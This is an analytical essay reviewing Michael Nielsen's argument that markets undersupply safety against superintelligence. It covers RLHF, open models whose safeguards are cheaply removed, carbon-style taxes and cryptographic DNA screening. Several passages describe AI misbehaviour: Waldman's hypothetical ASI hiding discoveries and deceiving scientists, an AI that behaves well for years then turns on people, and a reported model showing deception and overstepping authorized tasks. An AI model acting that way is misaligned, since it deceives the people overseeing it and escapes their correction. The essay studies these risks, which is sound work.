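Over the longer run, by Nielsen's figure, airline deaths per passenger have fallen roughly 50-fold in 50 years, or about 7.5 percent a year. He counts even the Boeing 737 MAX scandal as an example of the loop working, because it cost Boeing billions of dollars. He once asked the deputy head of safety at a major airline what single change he would make if he could do anything. The deputy head said he would turn the seats to face backward, which would be very slightly safer, but passengers hate it. Nielsen takes this as a sign of how strong the market demand for safety is in aviation, though it also shows that the market won't provide safety measures that customers refuse to accept.

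### Where the loop breaks

Markets supply much less safety when harm is slow, as with asbestos and cigarettes, or hard to see or measure. The same is true when harm is spread thinly over many people or falls on someone outside the sale, such as a family living downstream of a factory. Nielsen adds cases where nobody can establish a property right in the damage, and cases where the damage is to a society's norms or values. Economists often call all of this "externalities," a label he finds too simple. He defines non-market safety as safety that is not in companies' short-term commercial interest to supply. Seat-belt laws are an example, since many carmakers long opposed them.

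Refrigerators show both how markets improve safety and where they fall short. Early ones used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers switched to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). That solved the visible problem, but CFCs also damaged the ozone layer, a hidden problem that took decades to understand and an international treaty to fix. Even then, commercial interest helped. Du Pont, the largest maker of CFCs, had begun looking for substitutes more than a decade earlier, and after some hesitation it supported the switch, which would give it a new market.

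Nielsen fears that AI companies are repeating the switch from ammonia to CFCs. They fix the faults that customers notice, and the fixes help spread a technology whose worst dangers are slow, shared and hard to trace to any one company.

### Alignment as a selling point

Technical alignment is work on AI systems themselves to make them do what users intend and refuse what society judges unacceptable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers, and further training makes the model produce more of the kind they prefer. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic developed, the model criticizes and revises its own answers according to written principles. In 2016, Microsoft released a chatbot named Tay on Twitter, where it quickly learned from users to produce racial slurs and deny the Holocaust. Nielsen says this failure helped push OpenAI and Anthropic toward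 these methods. He believes nearly all the alignment work at the leading companies also serves their business goals, which makes it market-supplied safety.

Nielsen then argues that this work speeds up AI. RLHF made ChatGPT polite enough for the public, governments and the press, and ChatGPT's success set off a race for investment and talent. In the 2025 postscript, he expects the pattern to repeat, with each advance in alignment making the next, more powerful system acceptable to sell.

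Paul Christiano, who began developing RLHF in the mid-2010s, had already answered this charge in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), which defends his work from 2017 to 2020. He argued that RLHF did not yet matter much commercially, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that other people would have developed it by the time it did matter. He also expected safety researchers' accidental contribution to total AI progress to be small, because they are a small group and aren't trying to speed AI up. In his view, holding RLHF back would at best have created an "overhang," a store of unused capability that could be released suddenly later. He claimed only that RLHF research is good when it addresses real alignment problems.

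Readers then tried to estimate the effect in the comments on *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. One critic guessed that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion in extra AI investment, and attributed most of this to RLHF. A defender of the post replied that this was only 2 to 5 percent of the $200 billion to $500 billion that the critic thought the world was investing, and that without ChatGPT's release, artificial general intelligence would arrive perhaps one to four weeks later. The critic answered that the extra money went more directly toward general intelligence, and so counted for three to five times as much.

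They also disagreed about what RLHF had contributed. The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which seemed to have had a simpler kind of training. It behaved so badly that the critic thought it economically unviable. Others thought people liked ChatGPT because it was free and easy to use. One commenter argued that John Schulman's team, which built ChatGPT, would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good on its own.

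Nielsen calls Christiano's essay "thoughtful but unconvincing." Multiplying the defender's four weeks by the critic's factor of five gives a delay of 20 weeks, about 2 percent of the two decades at the middle of Nielsen's guess for ASI. A method that appreciably reduced the chance of losing control of an ASI could easily be worth that. But the estimate covers a single product, and Nielsen is worried about a series of products, each of which raises money for the next. The defender also suspected that drawing more people into the field mattered more than the delay. Alignment work has probably sped up AI, but nobody has shown by how much.

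### One aligned system is not enough

Even if one company builds an ASI that behaves perfectly, other people will build ASIs that may not. Nielsen named this the stability problem in January 2024, and he gives several reasons for it. Know-how spreads, particularly in San Francisco, where researchers move between rival laboratories, share houses and go to the same parties. Costs fall, so small teams can often match a frontier system a few years later. If a developer publishes a model, others can remove its safeguards with further training, and armed forces will want versions with fewer safeguards. More fundamentally, he thinks it will always be easier to build the unrestricted system, because understanding the world is a clear and fixed goal, while safeguards depend on what a society happens to find acceptable.

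The history of language models supports the claim about costs. When GPT-3 came out in 2020, people considered it huge and very expensive. Four years later, Nielsen points out, many openly published models were far better, and some had cost relatively little to train. But Nielsen's argument also requires that people can get models that no careful company controls, because even a cheap model can keep its safeguards if it runs on its maker's computers.

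Other people can remove a model's safeguards if its developer has published the model. Nielsen cites a 2023 study by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and his colleagues, in which removing an open model's safeguards cost only a few hundred dollars. The original model usually refused dangerous requests about biology, while the altered version gave some participants nearly all the key information they wanted. Nielsen grants that they could have found it in other ways, though perhaps more slowly, and that developers may learn to make safeguards that survive some retraining. For unpublished models, his argument depends on other people learning to build the same thing.

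Nielsen concludes that safety is a property of a system in a particular environment, not of the system alone. For example, no one makes a city safe from fire by redesigning matches. He therefore uses the term "alignment problem" for something much larger, which he described in December 2024 as aligning a whole civilization "so it ensures differential technological development, while preserving liberal values." In 2026, he asked how a civilization can "systematically supply safety sufficient to flourish and defend itself from threats" and still keep "humane values." The later version keeps the goal but drops the policy of differential technological development, which is an improvement because it is so hard to say which technologies are protective. In both versions, a civilization has to keep solving the problem as new technologies arrive.

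Nielsen admits that the 2026 wording may sound like "motherhood and apple pie." It leaves open how much safety is sufficient and how anyone would know, before a disaster, that a society had fallen short. In early 2024 he had considered a stricter version, in which a society would give protective technology absolute priority, but he suspected that such a society would harm itself through too much caution.

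### Could an aligned superintelligence solve the rest?

One reader of the 2025 talk proposed getting around the stability problem by aligning an ASI to a principle such as never developing technology that human institutions can't keep up with. People foresaw the nuclear chain reaction before anyone discovered fission, so an ASI should be able to recognize dangerous research early. This might well work for that ASI, but it wouldn't bind others unless the first was powerful enough to stop them.

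Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and a colleague of Nielsen's at Astera, thinks we may be heading toward a single dominant ASI, in which case alignment really is the goal. Nielsen replied that it would still be a subsidiary goal, and one the market is likely to supply well. He added that alignment work has probably brought such an ASI closer in time while also making it less likely, and he called the issue "genuinely very complicated." Byrnes's argument is stronger, because if one system is going to decide everything, nothing matters more than its goals, and the argument from instability no longer applies.

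Steve Randy Waldman thinks success at alignment would also be grim. In Interfluidity's *Alignment is confinement* (2025), a response to Nielsen's talk, he imagines an ASI that tries to maximize human welfare. Since people could use many of its discoveries to kill one another, it might decide to hide them, and even to deceive scientists who were getting close. If it understood that people also need to feel free, it might let them believe they were in charge, like a parent who loses games to a child on purpose. Human progress would end, and people would live as well-kept pets.

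Waldman's argument applies best to an ASI that weighs every consequence and has no rule against lying. An ASI that openly refused a short list of requests would restrict people no more than a pharmacist does. But a short list might miss dangers nobody has thought of, and an ASI with the discretion to catch those would be closer to the one Waldman fears. Nielsen similarly worries that even a well-aligned ASI would become something like Orwell's Ministry of Truth for the people who relied on it.

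Other readers defended the usual priority of preventing loss of control. An ASI that ran the farms and power stations, for instance, could kill everyone by ceasing to provide what people need. Another reader argued that the right strategy depends on whether anyone can control an ASI. If so, countries and companies should coordinate its development, and if not, they should probably pause. People who have lost control can no longer correct anything, so the safety loop Nielsen relies on requires someone to have solved the problem of control first.

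Most of Nielsen's argument holds up against these replies. Companies profit from much alignment work, it probably speeds AI up, and one aligned system won't protect the world unless it dominates all the others. But he also says that "at the margin it almost never makes sense to work on market-supplied safety," and that this mostly rules out alignment. That advice assumes the market already supplies enough alignment work, and his own account of markets gives a reason to doubt it. Companies will fix rudeness and errors because users complain about them. An AI that behaves well for years and then turns on people would cause harm that is slow, hidden and shared by everyone, which is the kind he says markets neglect. By his definition, research on that problem is largely non-market safety, even though it is also technical alignment.

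### Who gets hired

Nielsen believes that safety researchers are sincere, and he uses a simple model to explain why so many of them still do what companies want. He imagines 10,000 people working on safety, 1,000 of whom happen to do work that suits companies. The companies hire 300 people, all from that 1,000, whereas random hiring would have brought in only about 30 of them. Work that suits companies therefore makes up 10 percent of the field but 100 percent of the safety work inside the laboratories, even though nobody has changed their mind or acted in bad faith. The other 9,000 struggle for money and time, and newcomers can see which work leads to a job.

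The model shows that agreement among researchers at AI companies is weak evidence that they have chosen the right problem. It doesn't show that their work is bad. Drug companies hire chemists whose discoveries they can sell, and many of the drugs still cure people. The numbers alone also don't show that companies have captured the field, since 97 percent of the researchers work elsewhere. Capturing it would require the researchers inside companies to have more influence than those outside. If each of the 300 inside had ten times an outsider's resources, work that suits companies would rise from 10 percent of the total effort to 29 percent.

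### A test for AI companies

Nielsen seriously considered whether he had a duty to join an AI company. He held back because he could not tell a company that cares about non-market safety from one that only pretends to. He wanted to know whether any company was currently making "genuine and sufficient sacrifices" for it, and in 2024 he doubted that any of the leading companies was. He thought OpenAI had not kept its promise to be open, nonprofit and subject to a board that put humanity above profit, and that Anthropic had not kept its promise to concentrate on research instead of products that drive the market.

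OpenAI, Anthropic and, to some extent, DeepMind have all had unusual legal structures, apparently meant to change what counts as success for them. Nielsen expected these structures to fail, since all three seemed to be behaving like ordinary for-profit companies. He doesn't think the good intentions of staff or chief executives will change this. Over the long run, he argues, the companies that grow most will dominate, and they will support safety where it helps growth and suppress it where it doesn't.

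It explains OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra even better. Reuters (September 2026), in "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports," says that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and that the *Wall Street Journal* reported more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. Few businesses would want to buy such a model, and OpenAI had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on the market by November. Still, people who fear loss of control worry most about deception and overstepping, so here the market rewarded caution about a danger that Nielsen's critics put first.

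Nielsen's test may be too hard to pass. Almost any sacrifice that the public hears about improves a company's reputation, so a skeptic can always find a commercial motive. Du Pont would have failed the test because giving up CFCs suited its business. Yet Nielsen himself wonders whether every country would have supported the ozone treaties if Du Pont had fought them. It would be easier to judge whether a company had given up something it could not get back, such as a lead over a competitor.

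Nielsen advises against working for organizations building artificial general intelligence unless they are making major sacrifices for non-market safety. In 2025 he wrote, more harshly, that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic had probably made human extinction, or something similarly bad, more likely. He added that he had "never so desperately hoped" to be wrong. He suggests that people ask whether their work makes AI companies more central and powerful or builds capacity elsewhere, especially in governance and defense, and he thinks the second is nearly always better. He struggles with this himself, because even work on governance and defense will increasingly require AI, and using it strengthens the companies that sell it.

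## Ways to supply the safety that markets do not

Societies have sometimes supplied safety that no company had a short-term reason to provide. Nielsen counts several cases among humanity's greatest achievements, including the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, the US Clean Air Act, and the two treaties that protect the ozone layer (the 1985 Vienna Convention and the 1987 Montreal Protocol). He draws ideas about superintelligence from the ozone treaties and from the long effort to control fire.

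### The ozone treaties and the fire code

Under the Montreal Protocol, manufacturers replaced the CFCs in refrigerators with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't destroy ozone. The Protocol and the earlier Vienna Convention were the first treaties that every member of the United Nations ratified.

Nielsen says Du Pont's support helped because other manufacturers then followed. He compares the company to Saudi Aramco and ExxonMobil if they were about to become the world's largest renewable energy companies. The case shows what a treaty can do when the leading manufacturer stands to gain from it, but AI companies would not obviously gain from a treaty that restricted ASI. The repair was also not final, because HFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments amended the protocol in 2016 to phase them down.

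Nielsen thinks the successful treaties all relied on people responding better the worse they expect a threat to be. "The ozone hole" gave people around the world a shared idea to organize their work around. The comparison with ASI is weakest here. Scientists could measure ozone and trace the damage to one family of chemicals, and another chemical could cool a refrigerator just as well. Informed people still disagree about whether ASI is a threat, and some companies have begun to sow doubt about it out of self-interest. If deep understanding is as dual-use as Nielsen believes, there may also be no harmless substitute.

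Spending on fire safety shows how much a society will pay to make its surroundings safer. In 2026 Nielsen said the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on it as of 2014, though this seems to include losses from fires as well as the cost of protection. The money for protection goes to flame-resistant materials, building codes, alarms and fire services, with hardly any spent on making matches safer.

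He thinks a similar approach might work against engineered diseases. The researcher Carl Shulman has observed that laboratory space built to contain dangerous airborne germs costs only a small multiple of ordinary property in San Francisco. Both cost very roughly $1,000 a square foot. Nielsen argues that if biological disasters became common or severe enough, people might have both the means and the motive to protect every building.

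Many people dislike the fire code, but they put up with it because everyone knows that buildings burn. Most fires are also local, so a city can rewrite its rules after each bad one, whereas a recipe for ruin might leave nobody to rewrite them. Fire also behaves as it did in ancient Rome, but ASI might keep leading to new dangers, each needing its own defenses.

### Taxing danger

Nielsen suggests working on a Pigouvian tax for dangerous AI. This kind of tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, is a standard remedy in economics for sales that harm third parties. It charges the seller for that harm. Ideally the tax equals the damage done by one more sale, so that a sale goes ahead only if it is worth its full cost to society.

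In an invented example, an AI system has a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage, and therefore the tax, is $10 million a year. If the chance is one in 10,000, the tax is $1 billion. Disagreement about the odds therefore leads to equally large disagreement about the tax, which here ranges from an amount a large company would hardly notice to one that might change its plans. For a system able to wipe out humanity, Nielsen says the right tax would be essentially unbounded, which amounts to a ban.

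Carbon dioxide is a much easier case because people can measure emissions in tonnes and scientists have studied their effects for decades. Even so, Nielsen notes that the Obama administration put the social cost of carbon at roughly $50 a tonne, the first Trump administration at less than $10, and the Biden administration at over $200. He finds the fourfold gap between the two Democratic presidents more striking than the gap between the parties.

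Even the best-informed assessor might miss the danger of AI, much as early twentieth-century physics gave little hint of nuclear weapons. Nielsen also expects many in the industry to fight the tax. It would fall on people who use AI for good purposes, as an alcohol tax falls on responsible drinkers. He thinks this objection is weaker for AI, because harmless customers help pay for later systems that may be harmful.

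Nielsen would start with narrow taxes, for example on security vulnerabilities or misinformation, and learn from them. He also wonders whether a randomly chosen jury, or a body like the US Federal Reserve, could adjust the rates. Whoever sets the rates would still not know the odds of a catastrophe. Narrow taxes are also limited because they would work best for harms that happen often enough to be counted, and companies already have some reason to prevent those, since their customers notice them.

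Nielsen is also interested in new ways to fund public goods, which benefit people whether or not they pay, so markets supply too little of them. He says safety isn't strictly a public good, but markets undersupply it too. One design he cites, by Buterin and the economists Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl, uses a central fund to top up donations. A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of what people give, so it gets $10,000 if 100 people give $1 each, but only $100 if one person gives $100. This favors projects that many people value, which should include safety. But somebody has to put money in the fund, and one donor posing as a hundred could drain it. Nielsen thinks such mechanisms are worth exploring, though he isn't sure they would help, and he suspects that markets built from computer code would suit ASIs better than they would suit people.

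### Provably beneficial surveillance

A more direct approach is to watch for dangerous activity and stop it. The urban theorist Jane Jacobs argued in 1961 that city streets are safe partly because many different people keep an eye on them. Fire alarms and nuclear inspections also work by letting someone see a problem in time. But whoever watches other people gains power over them. Nielsen quotes Han Fei, a Chinese philosopher of the third century BCE, who recommended surveillance and heavy punishment to any ruler who wanted to keep the throne.

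Nielsen asks whether surveillance, and the policing that follows from it, could be sufficient to prevent catastrophic threats to society while being compatible with liberal values or strengthening them. Such surveillance would improve life for everyone except those who undermine the common good. He calls this "provably beneficial surveillance," adapting the computer scientist Stuart Russell's phrase "provably beneficial AI." In a 2018 talk, Ben Garfinkel had similarly explored how societies might gain more of the benefits of surveillance without more of its drawbacks.

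The idea has old roots. A search warrant lets the police enter a house, but only after a judge agrees. Habeas corpus obliges a jailer to justify a detention in court, and James Madison's separation of powers lets each branch of government check the others. Nielsen wants to extend this tradition with cryptography, so that institutions can audit one another and have reasons to do so aggressively. In the 2026 talk, he called the goal "humane values by design." A system that depends on trusted officials has a single point of failure, which he thinks is likely to lead to authoritarianism.

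Nielsen still regards surveillance as a last resort, and says this was the most unpleasant part of the essay to write. Privacy gives people room to try out thoughts that others would punish, and he doubts the world would have had Galileo, Jane Austen or Martin Luther King without it. Under Stalin and the East German Stasi, people who feared that a parent or child might betray them stopped experimenting with ideas and feelings. He expects a lasting solution to need more surveillance, but with existing ideas about governance, that surveillance might do as much harm as the dangers it is meant to prevent.

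### Screening synthetic DNA

Nielsen's most detailed example is the screening of synthetic DNA. A researcher can send a DNA sequence to a company as a computer file and receive the molecule in the mail. The process is simple enough that high-school students use it in an annual competition to build interesting organisms, but someone could also try to order parts of a dangerous pathogen.

When Nielsen wrote in 2024, companies in the International Gene Synthesis Consortium made roughly 80 percent of the world's synthetic DNA. They had voluntarily agreed to compare each order with a database of regulated pathogens and to check who their customers were. If a customer without permission ordered a sequence too similar to a known pathogen, the companies refused the order and told law enforcement. They also kept logs of every request and screening result for at least eight years, and were not required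 to encrypt the request data or ever delete it. A company, or a spy who broke into its logs, could learn a good deal about its customers' plans.

A collaboration called SecureDNA has built a prototype that uses cryptography to reduce this exposure. The screening service checks an encrypted version of the order, so it can flag a dangerous sequence without learning what an innocent customer is making. The company that makes the DNA still has to see the unencrypted sequence. Cryptography can also hide the list of dangerous sequences, and trusted experts could add to it without revealing the additions to anyone else.

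Another proposal deals with dangers that nobody recognized when the order came in. The company would keep a sealed, encrypted record of each order, which neither it nor the screening service could routinely read. If a new pandemic agent appeared, investigators could test whether it matched any of the sealed records. If one did, an independent authority holding a key would open it and identify the customer. Nielsen compares the key to a search warrant. Most customers' orders would stay secret, but someone planning an attack would know that investigators might later trace the order.

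The rules have changed a good deal since Nielsen wrote. ASPR's *synthetic nucleic acid screening*, a guide from the preparedness office of the US health department, recommends that suppliers verify who receives worrying sequences and that everyone involved keep records of the transfers. In 2024 the White House began to use research funding to press for screening. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US* told federally funded researchers that from April 26, 2025, they would probably have to check that their suppliers complied with a federal framework, although suppliers vouched for their own compliance.

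On November 5, 2026, the White House replaced that framework with a stricter policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes the main terms. Life scientists with federal funding may buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers, who must verify their customers, report flagged orders, and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will maintain the list of worrying sequences, verify the screening tools, and test them with simulated attacks. Except for limited offline use, benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorized. Violators can lose their funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one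 researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening, and can undercut a more careful rival. This is the problem Nielsen describes, that markets supply too little of some kinds of safety. Major American synthesis companies have responded much as Du Pont did, by endorsing a law for the whole US market. Two bipartisan bills are before Congress, and NTI wants lawmakers to combine them. Heads of the major AI laboratories and AI skeptics also support an open letter, reproduced by HEAL Security, that calls for mandatory screening and record-keeping. A later administration could rewrite the policy if there is no law.

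Specialists mostly welcomed the new US rules on synthetic DNA, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, though he wasn't sure NIST would get the money to do its part. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the rules apply only in the United States and that screening is one tool among many. She wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural outbreaks.

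Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are making similar efforts. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that, even without a treaty, foreign suppliers may adopt American standards so they can sell to American customers. Screening is still incomplete. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) list the funder Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030: more than 80 percent of suppliers screening both orders and customers, and 90 percent of them correctly identifying worrying sequences in realistic tests. The first target counts companies, so it isn't comparable with the consortium's 80 percent share of production.

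The American policy does more for safety than for liberal values, Nielsen's two conditions. The strengths NTI lists all concern detection and enforcement, including direct reports to authorities such as the FBI, and none protects a customer's secrets. SecureDNA's prototype suggests that a government could ask for both safety and protection of those secrets.

### Objections to watching

Many people tell Nielsen that pervasive surveillance always ends in tyranny. He replies that this can't be true of provably beneficial surveillance, because the definition rules it out. That is correct, but it doesn't show that such a system is possible. He argues more persuasively that societies are already sliding into surveillance in response to crises, often with systems designed by law enforcement or other powerful bodies, so it makes sense to look for something better. He also values people's instinctive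 hostility to surveillance, and worries that his idea may weaken it slightly.

DNA screening avoids the worst of this problem because it covers only orders for one kind of product at a limited number of suppliers, not the rest of a scientist's life. A recipe for ruin that used only common materials would offer no such checkpoint, so the authorities might have to watch nearly everybody. The success of DNA screening therefore doesn't show that the method would work against the dangers Nielsen fears most.

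Watchers may also see something and fail to understand it. Nielsen imagines a nineteenth-century military leader looking at the Manhattan Project in 1945. The leader could tell from its scale and secrecy that it mattered, but nineteenth-century physics would not explain why anyone was processing so much uranium. In the Second World War, German commanders didn't grasp how much Britain's air defense depended on radar, so they put too little effort into destroying the radar towers.

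Nielsen treats screening as a contest in which defenders must keep learning faster than attackers. He thinks small, harmless misuse could even help, as a mild infection helps the immune system. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes one recent adaptation, a proof of concept from Google DeepMind that puts a hidden watermark in AI-designed proteins without impairing their function. The watermark could help suppliers judge where a design came from, but only if the designer used a tool that adds it. With ASI, whoever had the best system would probably have the advantage in understanding, so defenders would need ASI too, which adds to the pressure to build it.

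Defense can also create dangers. In 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax to American media and political offices, killing five people and infecting many more. The FBI announced in 2008 that it believed the attacker was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax expert at an army biodefense laboratory who had helped with the investigation. Ivins died before any trial. If the FBI was right, the government had trained the attacker and given him access to the material. Nielsen says the case at least raises the question of whether biodefense programs do more good than harm, though they may also have prevented much worse attacks. Lists of dangerous pathogens pose a similar problem, since an attacker could use them as a guide.

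Encryption can keep such a list from customers and outsiders, but not from the experts who compile it. Nielsen therefore wants several layers of defense, so that no single failure is fatal. As one speculative layer, the biotechnology entrepreneur Hannu Rajaniemi imagines people wearing devices that detect germs and adjust the immune system in real time. But an attacker might turn such a device against its wearer.

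The word "provably" overstates what anyone can prove. Cryptographers can prove some things, given assumptions about which calculations are too hard to do. For instance, they can use a technique called secret sharing to split the key to the sealed DNA records among five institutions, so that any three can open a record and any two learn nothing. They can't prove that three of the institutions won't conspire, or that no official will expand the list of forbidden sequences for their own purposes. Nielsen accepts that cryptography has such limits, since someone with a gun can force a person to hand over a key. The 2026 talk's answer to whether surveillance can secure humane values by design is "Not with current understanding." The name is best read as describing an aim. The proofs would cover only parts of the system, and people would still have to run it honestly.

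### Preparing before a crisis

In the same talk, Nielsen said he would love to outline a grand program for supplying the missing safety, but that nobody is close to having one. People often tell him that ideas for making ASI safe are unrealistic or too slow. He replies that any major disasters AI causes in the next decade or two will radically change what is realistic, and that good ideas should be ready by then.

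DNA screening gives this some support. Fears about AI and pathogens pushed the government to act before any catastrophe, and officials had working practices to build on because the consortium's companies had been screening orders for years. In an emergency, a government is likely to adopt whatever plan is ready, so if only the police and intelligence agencies have finished plans, it will probably adopt theirs.
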